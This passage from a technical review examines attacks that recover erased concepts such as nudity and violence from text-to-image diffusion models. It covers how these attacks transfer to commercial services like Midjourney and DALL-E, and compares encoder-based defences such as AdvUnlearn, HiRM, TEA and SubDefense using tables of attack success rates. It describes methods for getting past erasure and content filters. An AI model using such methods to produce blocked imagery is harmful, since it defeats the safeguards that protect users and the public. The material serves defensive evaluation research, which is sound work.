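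| ESD | 35.79% | 9.47% | 54.0% | 49.2% |

With the image check on, the original model returned nudity for 29 of 95 prompts, while ESD without the check returned it for 34. The original model's weights were unchanged, but an observer who saw only these rates might think it had undergone the more thorough erasure.

The outcome depends heavily on the filter. The image check stopped about two-thirds of the original model's successes for nudity but only 14% of those for violence. A service with this model and check would seem fairly safe for nudity but barely protected against violence, even though its model could draw both.

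Prompt filters can have a similarly large effect. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks on erased models and rejected any prompt containing a word from a list of unsafe terms. With this filter, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on only 2% of nudity prompts for ESD, compared with 35.79% in Tsai and colleagues' test without a prompt filter. Some of this drop probably comes from the starting prompts, because Liu and colleagues used only prompts that ESD had blocked. P4D still reached 41.5% with the same filter, so a word list can affect two attacks very differently.

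### Ring-A-Bell on online services in 2023

In September 2023, Tsai and colleagues tried prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which searches using only a text encoder, on Midjourney, DALL-E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and a hosted version of SDXL. They report the average number of tokens they had to adapt in each prompt before the service produced the concept, but not success rates.

| Service | Tokens adapted for nudity | Tokens adapted for violence |
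|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| SDXL | 1.33 | 0 |

The adaptations mainly helped the prompts get past the services' filters. Tsai and colleagues used optimised prompts of 16 tokens for the services, so counts above 16 must include added text or repeated changes. The averages also suggest very small samples. Midjourney's figures are consistent with four prompts per concept, and SDXL's average of 1.33 is consistent with three.

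These numbers can't be converted into transfer rates because they describe only the effort behind prompts that eventually worked and don't include a count of prompts that never did. An adapted prompt also differs from the text that the search found, whereas a transfer test has to leave the text unchanged. Tsai and colleagues write that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Gen-2 would have blocked nearly all of the unedited nudity prompts. If so, transfer in the strict sense was close to zero for nudity on these services.

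Midjourney and Gen-2 needed far fewer changes for violence than for nudity, probably because their filters were less strict about violence. DALL-E 2 needed many changes for both. Tsai and colleagues attribute its greater resistance to its filtered training data and say that the other three services lack such filtering, but present no evidence about how those services' developers chose their data. Stricter prompt and image checks could also explain DALL-E 2's resistance.

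One example from DALL-E 2 separates the effect of the optimised text from that of the changes aimed at filters. An ordinary prompt with those changes produced no nudity in five tries, while a Ring-A-Bell prompt with the same kinds of changes produced it in all five of its tries. In this case, the optimised text must have done more than get past the filters, perhaps by describing nudity more strongly. Tsai and colleagues chose a single prompt for this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

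The example also shows that DALL-E 2 could draw nudity despite its filtered training data. Filtering may have missed some images, or the model may have combined related things it had learned, and neither possibility involves concept erasure.

### Tests on newer services

*AutoPrompt*, from October 2025, includes newer tests on commercial generators. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write readable endings for prompts and tried some of the resulting prompts on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. They report that the prompts transferred effectively. Their example images show that some did, but the main text gives no success rates for these tests.

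Liu and colleagues had also optimised these prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is not an erased model. Their commercial test therefore can't show whether prompts found on an erased model carry over to a commercial service. They did measure transfer among four protected models: ESD, Receler and AdvUnlearn, which are fine-tuned, and SLD-Max, which only adds guidance during sampling. The lowest rate was 9.76%, for prompts taken from ESD to AdvUnlearn, and the highest was 77.05%, for prompts taken from AdvUnlearn to SLD-Max. A similar count on Midjourney would have made the commercial claim much easier to assess.

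The 2026 studies of commercial systems use ordinary unsafe requests. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, for example, reports that Gemini blocked 87.1% of image edits with an unsafe purpose and GPT blocked 81.6%. When the request was neutral but the starting image was unsafe, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. These systems seem to respond mainly to the text of a request. The odd wording of recovery prompts might therefore hide their purpose from a filter or make them look suspicious, but the study doesn't test such prompts.

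*UniSAFE* (March 2026) separates two kinds of refusal. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model replies that it won't make the image. The study also counts how often a system accepts a request and returns a harmless result. GPT-5 had a higher rate of non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of those results were refusals. The open models showed no sign of working safety filters. Chin and colleagues did not separate their DALL-E 3 results in this way, so readers can't tell how often the prompts reached the image model.

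Refusal rates also depend on the kind of content. *FVH-Bench* (October 2026) tests requests for images that aren't overtly harmful but could support misuse. Eleven image generators refused an average of 2.45% of these requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest rate, at 5.38%. Prompts for such images would rarely need to get around a refusal, so a high success rate with them wouldn't be evidence of a strong attack.

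Filters can also confound comparisons between models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (March 2026) reports very low unsafe-image scores for DALL-E 2 and attributes them largely to filters that reject requests before the model makes an image. It then includes DALL-E 2 in its evidence that diffusion models are less prone to producing unsafe images than multimodal language models. If the filters caused most of the low scores, its scores are weak evidence about diffusion models. A fairer comparison would test both types of model without filters or with the same filters.

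No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often prompts optimised on erased models succeed when entered unchanged into current commercial services. The P4D results therefore describe DALL-E 3 and Midjourney as they worked in March 2024, and aren't a sound estimate for GPT Image 2 or later versions of Midjourney, whose models and filters may both be different.

### Evading a filter, drawing a concept and recovering it

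To show that a prompt evaded a filter, researchers need evidence that the filter would otherwise have stopped the request. They could check that the service refuses a plain request for the same image but accepts the optimised prompt. Acceptance alone isn't enough, because the service may have no filter for that content. Tsai and colleagues' violence prompts needed no changes on the hosted version of SDXL, so there may have been no filter to evade.

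A single image is enough to show that a model can draw a concept, if a person confirms what the image shows. The 35 or so successes on Midjourney are good evidence that its model could draw nudity in March 2024. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't draw a concept, since a filter may have blocked the prompt, a language model may have rewritten it, or an image check may have withheld the result.

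A prompt recovers an erased concept only if the original model could draw the concept, the erased model mostly fails to draw it from ordinary prompts, and the recovery prompt brings it back. Outside researchers can't test for recovery on a commercial service because they have no access to an earlier version of the same model and don't know whether the developer erased anything. Midjourney's 30.70% and DALL-E 3's 8.77% therefore don't show whether an erasure method failed or succeeded.

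Even if a company announced that it had used concept erasure, tests through its public service would still mix the effects of the erasure and the filters. The company could separate them by running the same prompts with the same random seeds on the model before and after erasure, with the filters off. It could then turn the filters on one at a time to see which failures each one adds.

Researchers can already do this with SDXL, because its weights are public. They could erase nudity from SDXL with UCE or ESD, then run the universal P4D prompts on the original and erased versions without any filter. The prompts that work on the original SDXL would form the test set, and plain requests for nudity would measure how often the erased version produces it without an attack. If the P4D prompts worked on the erased version when the plain requests failed, this would show that prompts found on older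 erased models can recover a concept from a newer one.

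## Defences aimed at what the erasure methods share

If recovery prompts transfer between erased models because most of them share a text encoder, changing the encoder should stop the transfer. Several teams have built defences on this idea since 2024.

### Training the encoder against attacks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduced AdvUnlearn. Several of them had also worked on UnlearnDiffAtk. Each round of training has two steps. First, an attack with the same loss as P4D looks for a vector that brings the concept back when it precedes the concept's name. The second step updates the weights $\theta$ so that this attacked prompt $c^*$ follows ESD's training target, while harmless prompts $\tilde c$ keep their original predictions:

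$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}$ is the squared distance from ESD's target, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the 243 harmless prompts. The team tried this on the denoiser and on the text encoder. The table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower values are better for both.

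| Training | Component trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original v1.4) | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn (attacks and harmless prompts) | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Training the encoder instead of the denoiser, with the same objective and nearly the same FID, cut the attack's success rate from 64.79% to 21.13%. This is good evidence that the encoder is the better place for this defence. Plain ESD on the encoder lowered the success rate further, but it also badly damaged ordinary images (FID 59.10), and such damage can by itself lower the success rate.

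AdvUnlearn also makes images match their captions less well, which FID doesn't measure. Its CLIP score for this match was 29.0, compared with 30.2 for ESD and 31.1 for the original model. Raising the weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 raised the CLIP score from 28.2 to 30.0, but it also raised the attack's success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Training is slow too. Each iteration takes 78.57 seconds, so the 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours on one GPU. Training with a one-step attack takes about three and a half hours, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeds on 28.87% of prompts.

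AdvUnlearn degrades the model less when it erases narrower concepts. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 2% against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD, and for churches it was 6% and 60%. AdvUnlearn's CLIP scores were 30.8 for Van Gogh's style and 30.5 for churches, close to the original model's.

Learned embeddings were much harder to stop. Concept Inversion recovered nudity in 39.44% of cases, Van Gogh's style in 28% and parachutes in 48%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned embedding can represent objects a model was never trained on, so some of these successes may not be recovery. But AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoiser, which can presumably still draw all these concepts. The search only has to find a vector that the retrained encoder turns into input that makes the denoiser draw the concept. Anyone with the weights could also undo the erasure completely by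 restoring the original encoder.

### Lighter changes to the encoder

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, change much less of the encoder. Their method, HiRM, trains only the first of its transformer blocks, where earlier research had located many visual attributes. But it measures the loss at the last block, where the encoder has combined those attributes into a complete meaning. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, one version pulls the final vector $h_t$ at each position towards a random unit vector $\hat r_t$, scaled by a constant $k$:

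$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-k\,\hat r_t\|^2$$

This version is called HiRM-R. A second version, HiRM-S, uses a meaningful target. For an artist's style, the target might be "painting". For nudity, it is the text vector minus the nudity direction that Ring-A-Bell computes.

UnlearnDiffAtk, run afresh on each model, succeeded on 22.54% of prompts for HiRM-R and 19.01% for HiRM-S, compared with 78.17% for the original model. The CLIP score fell from 31.5 for the original model to 30.4 for HiRM-R and 30.6 for HiRM-S. Diff-QuickFix, an older method that edits part of the same first block, had a lower CLIP score of 28.9, and the attack succeeded on 53.52% of prompts. Changing the shared encoder therefore doesn't guarantee much protection, which also depends on how the change is made.

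HiRM also shows a limit of the completion test, in which an erased model finishes an image that the original model began. When the erased model took over after five steps, HiRM-S completed 9.4% of images as the erased concept, compared with 42.7% for UCE, even though HiRM-S doesn't change any denoiser weights. A low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that the denoiser has lost the concept, because the text vectors can steer the image away from it.

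TEA trains the whole encoder with a discriminator, a small network that tries to tell whether a text vector came from a prompt with the concept or from a matching safe prompt. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, and a second loss keeps the safe prompts close to their original vectors. For nudity, 250 pairs of prompts and about five seconds of training are enough. *TEA* justifies this with a bound:

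$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_a,D_c)$$

$R_c$ is the chance that a prompt from the concept group produces the concept, and $R_a$ is the corresponding chance for the safe group. $D_a$ and $D_c$ are the distributions of the two groups' text vectors. The distance $d$ between these distributions is zero when no classifier in a chosen family can tell them apart.

The bound concerns the average risk over a given distribution of prompts. An attacker searches for an unusual prompt that works, rather than drawing one at random from the training distribution. TEA's resistance to recovery prompts therefore has to be tested in experiments.

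*TEA* tests three fixed sets of adversarial prompts for nudity, which come from Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion, another attack.

| Model | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original v1.4 | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 31.45 |
| ESD | 45.60% | 26.17% | 26.10% | 30.55 |
| UCE | 75.50% | 21.50% | 33.09% | 31.28 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.10% | 65.42% | 50.37% | 31.10 |
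| GLoCE | 3.80% | 0.00% | 5.51% | 30.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 29.17 |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 30.72 |

TEA and AdvUnlearn resist the attacks about equally well. On the P4D set, for example, the percentages are consistent with 6 successful attacks out of 272 against TEA and 3 against AdvUnlearn. TEA's images, however, match their captions better.

The other rows don't fit a simple version of the shared-encoder explanation. Safe-CLIP also fine-tunes the text encoder, but about half or more of the prompts still worked on it. Few worked on GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoiser instead. Changing the encoder is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to stop prompts found on other models.

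A further experiment fits the narrow-edit explanation better. When the researchers aligned only the positions of the words that name the concept, 28.30% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, compared with 1.20% when they aligned every position. The encoder mixes information between positions, so nearby words can carry the concept after its name has lost its effect. Aligning every position reduced image quality slightly, with the CLIP score falling from 30.88 to 30.65.

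TEA affects neighbouring concepts more as the number of erased concepts grows. After TEA erased one celebrity, a classifier still recognised other celebrities in 89.7% of images, almost the same as for the original model. This fell to 82.6% after TEA erased ten.

### Moving a repaired encoder to another model

If the protection is in the encoder, developers should be able to train it once and install it in related models. Zhang and colleagues trained the AdvUnlearn encoder with Stable Diffusion v1.4, then put it into v1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen without further training. DreamShaper and Protogen are customised models that differ more from v1.4 than v1.5 does.

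| Model | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The defence worked as well on v1.5, but was much weaker on DreamShaper and Protogen, which also lost more image quality. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder using the responses of v1.4's denoiser. A denoiser that responds differently may still generate nudity from vectors that are harmless with v1.4's.

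Lee and colleagues also tested a more distant transfer by installing HiRM-R's encoder in Flux, a newer generator that encodes prompts with both CLIP and a second encoder, T5. On Ring-A-Bell's 16-token prompts, the nudity rate fell from 88.42% to 37.89%, with no change in the CLIP score. The unmodified T5 encoder may account for some of the remaining successful attacks, since it still passes the prompt's original meaning to the denoiser. CA, trained directly on Flux, had a lower nudity rate of 11.58%.

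*TEA* also applies the method to the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including T5. The average attack success rate over the three prompt sets fell from 42.79% to 7.49%. The CLIP score fell from 32.25 to 31.13, a larger drop than on v1.4. The same encoders lowered all three attack rates on Flux without further training.

HiRM changes the encoder and ESD changes the denoiser, so developers can use both. On Flux, 41.05% of the 16-token prompts worked against ESD alone, and 12.63% worked against ESD with HiRM-R's encoder. If the two defences failed independently, about 16% would have worked against the combination. For the 77-token prompts, the expected figure is 14% and the measured figure is 4.21%. Few prompts that work against one defence seem to work against the other, which is a practical reason to use both. But adding HiRM-R doesn't always help. With CA, it slightly raised the success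 rate of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, from 3.20% to 4.40%.

### Blocking what an attack has found

A developer can also use an attack's output to repair a model that has already undergone erasure. SubDefense, the counterpart to SubAttack in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, works on the token embeddings at the entrance to the encoder. SubAttack first finds a set of vectors that bring the concept back, which become the columns of a matrix $V$. SubDefense then removes these directions from every token embedding $v_i$ in the vocabulary:

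$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-V(V^TV)^{-1}V^Tv_i$$

After this change, no weighted sum of vocabulary tokens can point in any of the removed directions. The next table shows attack success rates for nudity on ESD before and after the removal of 100 directions. The researchers reran each attack on the defended model, so the later figures come from new prompts and embeddings.

| Attack | ESD | ESD with SubDefense |
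|---|---|---|
| None | 18.11% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| Concept Inversion | 85.11% | 75.67% |
| SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |

The repair nearly stopped the text attack and only modestly worsened the CLIP score, which fell from 30.13 to 29.58, and FID, which rose from 18.23 to 19.20. But SubAttack found new directions among those that remained and still succeeded on 42.33% of examples. The directions that can produce nudity therefore extend well beyond the first 100, out of 768.

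The result for Concept Inversion is weaker than it looks because it depends on the model's owner controlling how embeddings enter the model. The attack's embedding doesn't come from the vocabulary, so cleaning the vocabulary can't affect it. The researchers also removed the 100 directions from each embedding that the attack produced, but someone running the model on their own computer could skip that step. Removing more directions eventually lowered the rate to 8.89%, but image quality deteriorates more sharply beyond 100.

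SubDefense's protection also varied across attacks and models. On UCE, with 20 directions removed, SubAttack's success rate for churches fell from 82.67% to 5.22%, while UnlearnDiffAtk's fell only from 61.67% to 39.78%. For nudity on UCE, UnlearnDiffAtk's rate fell only from 78.22% to 73.55%. On STEREO, a method that already trains against attacks, SubDefense reduced SubAttack's rate from 21.67% to 6.67%.

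Chin and colleagues had tried a much simpler defence in the P4D paper. They added recovery prompts found by P4D to the negative prompt, so that the sampler would steer away from them too. When P4D searched with this negative prompt active, its success rate fell from 25.44% to 19.62% for newly composed prompts and from 20.36% to 10.05% for prompts with inserted tokens.

With only 209 starting prompts, the smaller drop could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. The later rates match 41 and 21 prompts out of 209. The earlier rates don't match any whole number of prompts out of 209, so the researchers may have counted the two runs differently. Even if both drops are real, the known prompts covered only part of what the search could find.

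### Old prompts and new searches

Many erasure papers test robustness with prompt replay. They take a published set of recovery prompts, run it on the new model and report how often the concept appears. This is a transfer test, because other researchers found the prompts on earlier models or, for Ring-A-Bell, with the original text encoder. A low score shows that these prompts don't transfer to the new model, but a new search might still find prompts that recover the concept.

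Lee and colleagues report both kinds of test on the same models. The first two columns of results are for replayed prompts, and the last is for UnlearnDiffAtk prompts optimised separately for each model.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens, replayed | MMA-Diffusion, replayed | UnlearnDiffAtk, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original v1.4 | 95.79% | 67.90% | 78.17% |
| ESD | 78.95% | 57.40% | 74.65% |
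| CA | 52.63% | 7.00% | 42.96% |
| UCE | 6.32% | 11.60% | 35.21% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 6.32% | 21.20% | 53.52% |
| RECE | 1.05% | 0.40% | 21.83% |
| HiRM-R | 0.00% | 8.00% | 22.54% |
| HiRM-S | 1.05% | 3.30% | 19.01% |

None of the 95 replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts worked on HiRM-R, but the new search succeeded on 32 of 142 prompts. UCE and Diff-QuickFix look equally safe on their Ring-A-Bell scores alone, but the new search succeeded far more often against Diff-QuickFix. The MMA-Diffusion prompts also favoured UCE.

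The tests in the two columns start from different prompts and use different attacks, so the gap between them doesn't measure only what replay misses. For ESD and CA, the replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts did better than the new search. The largest gaps are on models where the old prompts rarely work, which is where a reader is most likely to take a low score as proof of safety.

Comparing two papers that use P4D holds the choice of attack constant. *TEA* replays P4D prompts, while Zhang and colleagues reran P4D on each model.

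| Method | P4D, replayed | P4D, new search |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 71.32% | 91.55% |
| UCE | 33.09% | 75.35% |
| ESD | 26.10% | 71.27% |
| SalUn | 5.15% | 12.68% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.10% | 19.72% |

The new search had a higher rate on all five and changed their order. AdvUnlearn beat SalUn, a fine-tuning method, on replayed prompts but lost to it under the new search. The two papers used different starting prompts and may have used different versions of each model, so the exact gaps are uncertain. SalUn also produces poor images, as its FID of 33.62 in Zhang and colleagues' test indicates.

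*TEA* also includes new searches with access to the weights, and reports that UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion each succeeded less often against TEA than against the other methods compared. In a passage on celebrity erasure, it gives UnlearnDiffAtk a success rate of 4% against TEA and 38% against GLoCE, which had looked nearly as safe as TEA under replay for nudity. The 4% may not refer to nudity, so it can't be compared directly with TEA's replay scores.

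Ring-A-Bell's old prompts are an especially weak test of a new encoder. The search selected tokens whose vectors in the original encoder were close to a target. Once a developer changes the encoder, the same tokens produce different vectors, so the reason for choosing them no longer applies. In the TEA experiment on word positions, the Ring-A-Bell score was 0.00% whether the researchers aligned every position or only the concept's words. Only the other two prompt sets showed that aligning just the concept's words was weaker.

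Prompts that newer attack methods found on other models have also done better against AdvUnlearn than the old P4D set did. About 17% of the nudity prompts ICER found on ESD worked on AdvUnlearn, as did about 10% of the prompts AutoPrompt found on ESD. Both methods produce readable text, which may survive a change of encoder better than odd strings of tokens.

### The case for fixed prompt sets

Defenders have good reasons to keep using replay. It takes little compute, since each prompt needs only an image or two. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* reports that UnlearnDiffAtk takes 906.6 seconds for each pair of prompt and seed, so 142 prompts with one seed each would take about 36 hours per model. Fixed prompts also give every model the same test, whereas the result of a new search depends on how well the researchers tune it.

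The third reason is that some attackers have no access to the model. *TEA* defines them as black-box attackers, who rely on prompt engineering or on prompts that transfer. A member of the public using an online generator is in roughly that position. For a company that keeps its weights private, a low replay score is useful evidence that copying known prompts from the internet won't work.

Results can be compared within a single table but not between papers, even when the papers use the same prompts and name the same erasure method. Lee and colleagues found that 11.60% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts worked on UCE, while *TEA* reports 75.50%, although both used a NudeNet threshold of 0.45. Lee and colleagues erased a list of nine nudity-related terms from each baseline, which may have made their UCE model more resistant.

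The argument about access is also incomplete, because a user who sees only a model's images can still search for recovery prompts. BEAP does this, and it recovered nudity from nearly all prompts on five erased models. All five kept the original text encoder, so the result may not carry over to AdvUnlearn, HiRM or TEA. A service could also limit or monitor repeated attempts, but a replay score doesn't measure whether the model would withstand them.

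Researchers could better test encoder defences by repeating Ring-A-Bell's encoder-only search on the changed encoder. This would take little more work than replaying the old prompts, because the search generates no images. They could then report results for the old and new prompts side by side, using the same starting prompts and detector.
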